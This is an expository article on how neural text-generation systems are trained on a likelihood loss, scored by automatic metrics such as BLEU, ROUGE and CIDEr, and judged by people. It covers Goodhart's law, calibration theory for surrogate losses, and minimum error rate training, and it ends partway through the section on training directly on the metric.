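# From training loss to automatic metric to human judgment: chains of proxies in language generation

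## From training loss to human judgment: the terms and the two gaps

Natural language generation is the part of computer science that deals with programs that write text, such as translations, article summaries and descriptions of photographs. Most of these programs are now neural networks, which engineers train on examples to lower a number called the training loss. Engineers then compare the finished system with its rivals using an automatic metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, which a program computes by matching the output against a text that a person wrote. Their ultimate goal is text that readers judge to be accurate and clear. They use the loss as a proxy for the metric because the metric is awkward to train on, and the metric as a proxy for readers' judgments because collecting those is slow and expensive.

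Researchers can prove results about the link between training loss and automatic metric, and they can mostly close that gap by training on the metric itself. The link between metric and human judgment has no such theory, only correlations that researchers measured on the systems available at the time. It often weakened once the metric became the training target.

### Training on the next word

The whole chain is easiest to see in translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that Google built for its translation service. The network is trained on pairs of a source sentence $X$ and its translation $Y^*$, called the *reference*. More generally, a reference is any translation, summary or answer that a program compares with a system's output. People usually write the references, though some recent projects use a strong language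 model instead.

The network writes from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words so far. (Google's system works with fragments of words, which makes no difference to the argument.) The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

$$P_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, X)$$

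Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights so as to make the references probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}, X)$$

summed over all the training pairs. If the network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. The method goes by the names of maximum likelihood and cross-entropy training. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, use an older name, teacher forcing, which points to a detail of the formula that matters later: the words before position $t$ are always the reference's words, never the network's own.

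The training loss $L$ is a *surrogate loss*, a quantity that engineers minimize in training in place of the one on which they will score the system. It is easy to minimize because it changes smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to move them. BLEU and ROUGE, by contrast, count words in finished text. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every chosen word the same, so the score doesn't change and its derivative is zero.

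### BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

The main reason to score text by program is that human evaluation takes so much time. In *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the summarization metrics of that name, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarization contest, would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. That is too much work for a research group that wants to test a change every day.

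BLEU came first. Papineni and colleagues devised it for translation in the early 2000s, and it rests on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, one asks what share of the candidate's n-grams also occur in a reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{cand}}(g),\ \max_j \mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{ref}_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{cand}}(g)}$$

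The sum runs over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the candidate, and $j$ runs over the references. The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it, a candidate that repeats "the" eight times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping allows only two matches, and the precision falls to 2/8.

Precision alone would still favor a system that wrote only the few words it was sure of, so BLEU includes a penalty for short output. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

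$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the candidate, $r$ is the length of the closest reference and the weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each. The exponential of the average logarithm is a geometric mean. It follows that a single $p_n$ of zero drives the whole score to zero, and many implementations therefore apply *smoothing*, a small correction that keeps empty counts from doing this. The problem seldom arises in BLEU's intended use, since Papineni and colleagues meant it for whole test sets, where one adds up the counts over all the sentences before dividing.

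ROUGE looks from the other side. Lin defined ROUGE-N as n-gram *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the candidate:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in \mathrm{ref}} \mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g \in \mathrm{ref}} \mathrm{count}(g)}$$

Recall alone favors long summaries, and later papers mostly report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines recall $R$ with the corresponding precision $P$.

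ROUGE-L drops the fixed $n$. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

with $\beta = 1$ giving the ordinary F1. Lin's own example shows what this buys. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word run, so ROUGE-2 cannot tell them apart. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to one and 0.5 to the other. That is the right order, although half marks is generous for a summary that has the wrong people dead.

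The usual metric for image captions is CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014). It counts n-grams of one to four words, gives less weight to those that occur in the captions of many different images, and averages the cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted counts and those of each human caption. CIDEr is still in use, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same formula for scoring descriptions of traffic scenes.

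BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr are *hand-written metrics*, fixed formulas that anyone can check on paper. A *learned metric*, such as BLEURT or COMET, uses a trained model to produce the score.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the meeting was not cancelled by the board", and two systems offer these translations:

- Candidate A: "the meeting was cancelled by the board"
- Candidate B: "the board did not call off the meeting"

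A reader who knows the source would accept B and reject A, which states the opposite of the truth. The counts are as follows.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-grams found in the reference | 7 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| 2-grams | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| 3-grams | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 4-grams | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | $e^{1-8/7}$ = 0.867 | 1 |
| **BLEU, no smoothing** | **0.52** | **0** |
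| ROUGE-1: recall, precision, **F1** | 7/8, 7/7, **0.93** | 5/8, 5/8, **0.63** |
| ROUGE-2: recall, precision, **F1** | 5/7, 5/6, **0.77** | 2/7, 2/7, **0.29** |
| ROUGE-L: recall, precision, **F1** | 7/8, 7/7, **0.93** | 3/8, 3/8, **0.38** |

For A, the product of the four precisions is $1 \times 5/6 \times 3/5 \times 1/4 = 0.125$. Its fourth root is 0.595, and the brevity penalty lowers it to 0.52. The missing "not" lowers A's score very little. It removes one word from the count, prevents the few n-grams that span the gap from matching, and makes the sentence one word short.

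Every difference in wording lowers B's BLEU score. B has "call off" where the reference has "cancelled", and an active verb where the reference has a passive one. It shares the words "the" (twice), "board", "not" and "meeting" with the reference. The only matching pairs are "the board" and "the meeting", and no run of three words matches, so the score is zero.

The zero may come from using a test-set metric on a single sentence, but a metric meant for single sentences still ranks this pair in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues, who had the same concern, used a substitute they called GLEU, which pools all the n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. GLEU gives A 16/26, or 0.62, and B 7/26, or 0.27.

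Adding references can raise the score of a good paraphrase, but it doesn't lower the score of a fluent sentence that says the opposite of the source. If a second translator had written B's sentence, B would score a perfect 1. A would still score 0.52, because another reference can't remove the matches A already has.

This artificial pair was chosen to make the metrics fail, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. BLEU can do much better on real outputs. Chang and colleagues found that, with several references, it agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers almost as often as a large model trained to predict those preferences.

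### The surrogate gap and the intention gap

Candidate A scores well but has the wrong meaning. The *intention gap* is the difference between doing well on the automatic metric and producing what people want.

The *surrogate gap* lies one link earlier in the chain. It is the difference between doing well on the surrogate loss and doing well on the automatic metric. Suppose two networks make the same predictions for the example sentence except for the word after "the meeting was", and each outputs its most probable word. The first network gives the reference word, "not", a probability of 0.40 and "cancelled" 0.45. The second gives "not" 0.35 and "cancelled" 0.30, and spreads the rest thinly over other words. The first network has the lower training loss, since $-\log 0.40 = 0.92$ is lower than $-\log 0.35 = 1.05$. But it then writes "cancelled", which produces candidate A and a BLEU score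 of 0.52, while the second writes "not", reproduces the reference and scores 1.

We might hope that this kind of disagreement between the loss and the metric would shrink with enough data and a flexible enough network, and whether it must shrink can be answered mathematically. Because a computer can calculate both the loss and the metric for any output, researchers can look for a theorem that relates them, or train on the metric instead.

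Neither course is open for the intention gap, because no formula exists for what readers want. Researchers instead collect human ratings of some outputs, compute the metric on the same outputs, and report the correlation. This is real evidence, but only about the kind of output in the sample. For example, a translation system that was not tuned for BLEU would seldom drop small words while keeping long runs of the reference intact. A correlation measured on such systems is weak evidence about a system that training has pushed to do this.

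### Why practitioners wanted to train on the metric

In the mid-2010s, the surrogate gap seemed the more pressing of the two gaps, and researchers had specific complaints about likelihood training.

Wu and colleagues objected that the training loss does not rank wrong outputs. After "the meeting was", the loss depends only on the probability of "not". The remaining probability could go to "never", which nearly preserves the meaning, to "cancelled", which reverses it, or to "purple", and the loss at that position would be the same. The same problem applies to whole sentences. Candidate B is a correct translation, but for this training pair it counts only as a sentence other than the reference, just as gibberish would. A network does learn much of the missing ranking indirectly, because "never" and "not" occur in similar places across millions of sentences, but the loss does not enforce it.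 Paulus and colleagues make a related point about summaries. An article has many good summaries that differ in wording and sentence order, which ROUGE allows for to some extent but likelihood does not.

The other complaint is *exposure bias*, which Ranzato and colleagues named in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Under teacher forcing, the network always predicts the next word from a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Suppose it has written "the meeting was cancelled", which contradicts the source sentence. Training on this pair never included that beginning, so the network was not trained to limit the damage, and one error can lead to others. Paulus and colleagues describe these errors as accumulating during generation, which suggests that long outputs should suffer more than short ones.

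Exposure bias and the lack of ranking are separate complaints, though writers sometimes conflate them. Exposure bias concerns the beginnings that the network is trained to continue. The lack of ranking concerns the quantity that training minimizes, and it would remain even if the network generated every beginning itself. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, uses "exposure bias" more broadly, to also cover the switch from cross-entropy in training to other metrics in testing.

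Training on the metric addresses both problems. The network writes its own translations, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The network now learns from its own partial translations, including their mistakes, and candidates A and B, which likelihood treated alike, get different scores. Gehrmann writes that evaluation metrics look well suited to serve as a reward because people designed them as proxies for human judgment.

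In the worked example, though, BLEU ranks the two candidates in the wrong order. A network that wrote both while training on BLEU would learn to prefer the false sentence. Paulus and colleagues, who trained on ROUGE themselves, warned that a system can raise such a score without its output becoming more readable or more relevant.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had met the same difficulty forty years earlier. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this wording from the British economist Charles Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the name to a paper on British monetary management that Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975.

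In Goodhart's own account of how his law arose, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far been most steadily related to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measure each country had chosen as its target.

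A researcher who adopts BLEU because it correlates with human ratings and then trains on it is in much the same position as those central banks. How much the correlation weakens should depend on the *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly training or selection has pushed outputs toward a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about proxies in general. But Goodhart meant his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much pressure a given measure can withstand. For BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, that estimate has to come from experiments in which researchers trained on the metric and then asked people to read the outputs.

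## What can be proved about a surrogate loss and its metric

Statisticians first proved a link between training loss and metric for a much simpler task than translation, in which a program chooses between two labels. For all the usual losses, a system that does nearly as well as possible on the loss must also do nearly as well as possible on the metric. This result carries over to whole sentences in principle, but the constants can become so extreme that it has no practical use.

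### Choosing between two labels

A spam filter might compute a score $f(x)$ for each message $x$ and predict "spam" ($y=+1$) if the score is positive and "not spam" ($y=-1$) otherwise. The *0-1 loss* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its expected value $R(f)$ is the error rate. Some messages are ambiguous, so even the best possible predictor has some error rate $R^*$. The *excess risk* $R(f)-R^*$ is how much the filter's error rate exceeds this minimum.

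The 0-1 loss has the same drawback as BLEU because its derivative is almost always zero. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a review of the theory of neural networks, note that even finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a manageable time. The problem is easy if some linear classifier gets every training example right, but this rarely happens with real data.

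The usual solution is to replace the 0-1 loss with a *convex surrogate*, a bowl-shaped function $\varphi(\alpha)$ of the margin $\alpha = y f(x)$. The margin is the true label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. For linear models, convexity ensures that any local minimum is a global minimum. Common choices are the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$, the squared loss $(1-\alpha)^2$, the exponential loss $e^{-\alpha}$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Likelihood training with a two-word vocabulary minimizes the logistic loss.

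Write $R_\varphi(f)$ for the expected surrogate loss and $R_\varphi^*$ for its lowest possible value. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that for every predictor and every distribution of the data,

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

where the function $\psi$ depends only on the choice of surrogate.

| Surrogate | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest excess error rate when the excess surrogate loss is 0.01 |
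|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Squared | $\theta^2$ | 0.10 |
| Exponential | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.14 |

To see where $\psi$ comes from, look at a single input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. A score of $\alpha$ there has an expected surrogate loss of

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

Compare the lowest value of $C_\eta$ over all scores with its lowest value over scores of the wrong sign. The difference is the least surrogate loss that a wrong decision can add. If $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$, a wrong decision raises the error rate by $\theta$, and $\psi(\theta)$ is this difference. For the squared loss the best score is $2\eta - 1$, with an expected loss of $1-\theta^2$. The best score that still gives the wrong answer is 0, with an expected loss of 1, so $\psi(\theta)=\theta^2$. Averaging over inputs, with Jensen's inequality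 for the convex function $\psi$, gives the theorem. (For surrogates that aren't convex, the difference may not be convex either, and the theorem then uses the largest convex function that lies below it.)

Suppose the label is $+1$ with probability 0.55, and the filter gives a score of 0, which counts as a prediction of $-1$. Its error rate is 55%, while the best achievable is 45%. Its expected squared loss is 1, while the best achievable is 0.99. The excess squared loss is only 0.01, but the excess error rate is 0.1, which is exactly the limit in the table. Guaranteeing an excess error rate of at most 0.01 would require an excess squared loss of at most 0.0001.

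Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no larger $\psi$ holds for all distributions. But the square root is a worst case that arises where the two labels are almost equally likely. If the label probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess surrogate loss, even for the squared loss.

A surrogate has *calibration* if driving its excess risk to zero also drives the excess risk of the target to zero. A convex $\varphi$ is calibrated if and only if it has a negative derivative at zero. All four losses above meet this condition. The function equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for negative margins and $e^{-\alpha}$ for positive ones is convex and decreasing, but it is not calibrated because it has a kink at zero. Whenever the more likely label has a probability below two thirds, the score that minimizes this loss is 0, which does not show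 which label is more likely.

The theorem guarantees much more than the upper bound people sometimes use to justify a surrogate. Every calibrated surrogate, after rescaling, lies above the 0-1 loss, so a low surrogate loss forces a low error rate. But if every message is spam with probability 0.7, the lowest possible squared loss is 0.84, and the bound only guarantees that the filter's error rate is at most 84%. By the theorem, the error rate approaches 30%, the best achievable, as the squared loss approaches its minimum.

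### From labels to whole sequences

A translation system also chooses among labels, in a sense, with one label for each of a great many possible sentences. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, analyzed the theorem in this setting. Their system scores each of $k$ possible outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. A task loss $L(\hat y, y)$ measures how bad the output $\hat y$ is when the reference is $y$.

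In place of $\psi$ they use a *calibration function*. At a single input,

$$\zeta(\varepsilon) = \inf\big\{\text{excess surrogate loss} \;:\; \text{excess task loss} \ge \varepsilon\big\}$$

where the infimum runs over all scores the model may produce and all probability distributions over the correct output. It is the smallest excess surrogate loss at which the system could still be $\varepsilon$ worse than necessary on the task. If training gets below $\zeta(\varepsilon)$, or below a convex function that lies under it, the excess task loss is less than $\varepsilon$. A large calibration function is therefore good news, and a tiny one means that training must be extremely precise before it guarantees anything.

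Osokin and colleagues computed this function exactly for a quadratic surrogate, which trains the score of each output toward minus its task loss:

$$\Phi(f, y) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\big(f_c + L(c,y)\big)^2$$

They compared two task losses. The 0-1 loss on whole sequences counts any output other than the reference as a complete failure. The *Hamming loss* is the share of positions at which the output differs from the reference, here for sequences of $T$ yes-or-no labels. The results were

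$$\zeta_{\text{0-1}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}, \qquad \zeta_{\text{Hamming}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8T}$$

Both are positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the surrogate is calibrated for both losses. But $k$ grows exponentially with sequence length. For $T=20$ there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible outputs. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.1, the surrogate has to come within 0.00006 of its minimum for the Hamming loss, and within 0.0000000024 for the 0-1 loss. The number of training steps in their guarantee grows as $1/\zeta(\varepsilon)^2$. With everything else equal, the 0-1 loss would need almost 700 million times as many steps as the Hamming loss, and the other constants in the guarantee are also worse for the 0-1 loss.

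The theorem still holds for text, but no training run could meet its condition. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $10^{89}$ sentences of 20 words, so the required precision for the 0-1 loss is around $10^{-92}$, far below a computer's rounding error.

The 0-1 loss does so badly because it gives no partial credit, so what the system learns about one sentence doesn't help it with similar sentences. The Hamming loss gives partial credit by breaking the task into $T$ small questions, but its good result also requires the model to score a sequence by adding up separate scores for its positions. Osokin and colleagues showed that without this constraint, the calibration function for Hamming lies between $\varepsilon^2/4k$ and $\varepsilon^2/2k$, about as bad as for the 0-1 loss.

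Hamming loss suits tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, but it is a poor stand-in for BLEU or ROUGE because one dropped word shifts all the later words out of position. The F-score is closer to these metrics. For a predicted set of words $z$ and a reference set $y$, it equals $2|z\cap y|/(|z|+|y|)$, which is the F1 version of ROUGE-1 if one ignores repeated words. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018), in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses*, studied a least-squares method for such measures and derived the constant that multiplies the error bound for each one. With $m$ possible words, the constant is $2^{m/2}$ for the 0-1 loss, $\sqrt2\,m$ for the F-score and $1/2$ for Hamming. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it is about 42,000 for the F-score and $2^{15000}$ for the 0-1 loss. The result covers choosing a set of words but not ordering them.

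An uncalibrated surrogate is sometimes preferable to a calibrated one. The structured support vector machine, a standard method of the 2000s that extends the hinge loss to sequences, is not calibrated in general, yet it often works well. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin, 2018) extended the theory to such cases. An uncalibrated surrogate may still guarantee that the excess task loss falls to some level, say 0.2, but no lower. If it reaches that level exponentially faster than a calibrated surrogate, a practitioner with a finite training budget should prefer it.

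### Models that cannot represent every function

The 2006 theorem compares a predictor with the best of all possible functions, but a real network has a fixed architecture and can represent only some of them. Even when the surrogate is calibrated, the model with the lowest surrogate loss in this restricted class may not have the lowest error rate.

A newer line of work proves bounds for a given class of models $\mathcal H$, under the name of *$\mathcal H$-consistency*. Let $\Delta_L$ be the difference between a model's expected task loss and the best in the class, and let $\Delta_\Phi$ be the same difference for the surrogate. The bounds have the form

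$$\Delta_L + M_L \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\Delta_\Phi + M_\Phi\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$, typically a multiple of $t$ or of $\sqrt t$. The terms $M_L$ and $M_\Phi$ are *minimizability gaps*. Each compares the best single model in the class with what one could achieve by picking a different model from the class for every input. When the class contains all functions, the bound turns into one of the older kind, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives the theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe as a special case.

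The latest of these results give a linear bound for a smooth loss. Smooth losses such as the logistic are easy to minimize, but their curvature near zero leads to square-root bounds. The hinge loss has a linear bound, but its kink slows down gradient methods. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) use a loss that is a straight line of slope $-1$ for margins between $-1$ and $1$ and a smooth curve outside that range, with matching slopes where the pieces meet. For two labels, they prove the bound with $\Gamma(t)=t$. If the minimizability gaps are zero, an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the squared loss.

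They prove the same linear bound for structured outputs, with a loss that adds up a term for every pair of possible outputs. That sum is too large to compute for long sequences, so they estimate its gradient from randomly sampled pairs. In one test, they labeled words with parts of speech, increasing the number of tags to 4,000 so that the task would require more computation. Their method reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds. A conditional random field, the standard likelihood-trained model for such tasks, needed 78.4 seconds with the same underlying network.

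The linear bound does less to avoid the problem of exponentially many outputs than it seems to. Osokin and colleagues point out that multiplying a surrogate by a constant multiplies its calibration function by the same constant, so the coefficient means little until the scale is fixed. A sum over all pairs of outputs is extremely large. Dividing it by the number of pairs would give it an ordinary size, but would put that number back into the bound as a factor.

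The restriction to a class of models is also milder than it sounds. Mohri and Zhong assume that the class is *complete*, meaning that for any single input and any score, some model in the class gives that input that score. Straight lines with an adjustable height satisfy this, even though some sets of points don't lie on any one line. The minimizability gap accounts for the failure to fit all inputs at once. If training finds the model with the lowest surrogate loss in the class, then $\Delta_\Phi=0$, but the right-hand side is still $\Gamma(M_\Phi)$. When the gap is positive, even perfect training doesn't guarantee the best metric score in the class.

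### A bound for likelihood training

The factor of $1/k$ comes partly from the quadratic surrogate, which spreads its penalty over all $k$ outputs. Translation systems train on likelihood instead, which can be analyzed with a short argument that does not involve $k$.

Fix one source sentence. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the people who produce the references would translate it as $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$. Let $\ell(z,y)$ be a metric loss between 0 and 1 for the output $z$ against the reference $y$, such as one minus a sentence-level BLEU score. The expected metric loss of an output is

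$$L_p(z) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ell(z,y)$$

under the true distribution, and $L_q(z)$ is the same sum with $q$ in place of $p$. The system doesn't know $p$, so suppose it returns $z_q$, the output with the lowest expected loss under its own probabilities. Call the truly best output $z_p$. The excess metric loss splits into three parts:

$$L_p(z_q) - L_p(z_p) = \big[L_p(z_q)-L_q(z_q)\big] + \big[L_q(z_q)-L_q(z_p)\big] + \big[L_q(z_p)-L_p(z_p)\big]$$

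The middle bracket is at most zero, because $z_q$ is the best choice under $q$. Each of the other two is the difference between the expected losses of one fixed output under $p$ and $q$. Since $\ell$ lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the *total variation distance*, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|$. The excess is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$.

This connects to the training loss through the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

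$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The expected training loss on this source is $-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$, which is lowest when $q=p$. The divergence is the amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum, so it is exactly the excess risk of the surrogate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Putting the two together,

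$$L_p(z_q) - L_p(z_p) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The same bound holds on average over many source sentences, with the average divergence under the root. So likelihood is a calibrated surrogate for every metric of this kind at once, provided that the system can compute the metric and chooses its output accordingly. (That proviso already excludes readers' judgments.)

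The result also follows from a general theorem in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019). By that theorem, the calibration function of the logistic loss for 0-1 loss is at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ for any number of classes. Subtracting 1/2 from the metric loss, which changes no decision, raises this lower bound to $\varepsilon^2/2$ and gives the bound above. For two labels, the bound above is tighter than the bound of four times the square root that *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) quotes from earlier work on the logistic loss.

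Although $k$ no longer appears in the bound, the difficulty remains in the divergence, which compares distributions over whole sentences and adds up over the words. A divergence of 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) guarantees an excess metric loss of at most 0.1, and 0.02 nats guarantees at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1 and gives no information, since a loss between 0 and 1 can never have an excess above 1.

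For a sentence of 25 words, 0.5 nats is 0.02 nats per word. Engineers often report the training loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. The model's perplexity must be within about 2% of the lowest achievable for the bound to be informative, and within about 0.02% to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1. Nobody can check either condition directly, because the measured loss is the divergence plus the entropy of $p$, and the entropy of human translation is unknown.

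A better proof could not improve the bound much. Suppose there is only one correct translation, and the model gives it a probability just under one half and gives the rest to a single wrong sentence that shares no words with it. The system then returns the wrong sentence and gets the worst possible score, although the divergence is barely more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Total failure is therefore possible at a divergence only slightly above the one where the bound becomes vacuous.

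Both networks in the cancelled-meeting example exceed the limit. If the reference were the only correct translation, the word "not" alone would add more than 0.9 nats to each network's divergence, so the theorem cannot distinguish the network that dropped the word from the one that kept it.

### What the guarantees assume

All these results start from a small excess surrogate loss. Whether a real system gets one is a separate matter, and it depends on the model, the data and the training. The 2021 review by Bartlett and colleagues puts the first two into one formula for the two-label case. For a surrogate whose slope is never steeper than 1 and a class of models $\mathcal F$ trained on $n$ examples, with high probability,

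$$\psi\big(R(\hat f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; 4R_n(\mathcal F) + O\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big) + \Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\Big]$$

The last bracket is the approximation error, which is zero only if the class contains a best possible predictor. The term $R_n(\mathcal F)$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise on $n$ examples. It grows with the richness of the class, so enlarging the model reduces the approximation error but increases $R_n(\mathcal F)$. Modern networks can fit noise almost perfectly, which makes $R_n(\mathcal F)$ too large for the formula to guarantee anything. They still predict well, and the review's main subject is why.

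These guarantees also require a daunting amount of data. In the 2018 analysis by Nowak-Vila and colleagues, the bound on the excess task loss falls as $n^{-1/4}$ without further assumptions about noise, so cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many examples.

Training must also find the minimum. It does with a convex surrogate and a linear model. With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the weights, and minimizing it is NP-hard in the worst case even when the surrogate is convex. In practice, gradient methods usually find a near-perfect fit to the training data when the network is large enough, so this assumption probably causes fewer problems than the others.

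How the system chooses its output matters more. The bound for likelihood training assumes a decoder that returns the output with the lowest expected metric loss, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Most translation systems have instead used beam search, which extends a few promising partial sentences word by word and returns the most probable complete sentence it finds. The most probable sentence minimizes expected 0-1 loss, but it may not minimize expected loss when the metric is BLEU.

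Suppose a model gives sentence A a probability of 0.4 and sentences B and C 0.3 each. B and C are near-paraphrases, with a metric loss of 0.2 against each other, and A has a loss of 0.9 against both. The expected loss of A is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$, and the expected loss of B is $0.4\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.42$. A perfect beam search returns A, whose expected loss is 0.12 higher than B's, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right and the divergence is therefore zero. More data and a bigger network can't remove this part of the surrogate gap. Nowak-Vila and colleagues make the same point about conditional random fields. These models are in general not calibrated to any particular loss if the decoder returns the most probable output, but a decoder that uses the loss makes them calibrated to any loss that splits into the same parts as the model.

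Finally, the metric has to be an average over sentences, because the proofs treat one input at a time and then take the expectation. ROUGE meets this condition when it is averaged over summaries, as it usually is. Standard BLEU does not, because it pools its counts over the whole test set. For example, a translation that is two words short brings no brevity penalty if another is two words too long. The best output for one sentence therefore depends on the outputs for all the others, and no function $\ell(z,y)$ of a single output and its reference can express the score. Mohri and Zhong argue that their method extends to BLEU because n-gram matches add up along a sentence. However, the geometric mean and the brevity penalty don't add up in this way. A guarantee of this kind requires a sentence-level substitute such as GLEU, and it then applies to the substitute, not to BLEU.

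## How a metric is optimized directly

The bounds on likelihood training guarantee almost nothing about the metric at realistic levels of training loss, so researchers tried training on the metric itself. The metric's derivative is almost always zero, so the oldest widely used method searches for the points where the score jumps. Later methods maximize the expected score over all the model's possible outputs, because this expected score changes smoothly with the weights.

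### Exact line search over a few weights

Before neural networks, a statistical translation system scored each candidate translation $e$ of a source sentence $f$ with a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m h_m(e,f)$$

The features $h_m$, often only a dozen or so, were numbers such as the candidate's length or its log-probability under a language model. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights $\lambda_m$ that give the best metric score on a development set. The method takes as input the reference translations and, for each source sentence, a list of the system's $N$ best candidates.

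The method changes the weights along one direction at a time. If $t$ is the distance moved, each candidate's score is a straight line in $t$. Suppose one sentence has three candidates with scores $3-t$, $2$ and $t$. The system outputs the first candidate when $t$ is below 1, the second when $t$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $t$ is above 2, so the program needs to check only three intervals. It collects the breakpoints, where the output changes, for all the sentences, computes the metric in each interval between them and moves to the best one. Then it tries another direction, and it periodically translates the development set again to add new candidates to the lists.

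The program needs no derivative. It can add up n-gram counts over the whole development set in each interval, so it optimizes standard BLEU, including the brevity penalty.

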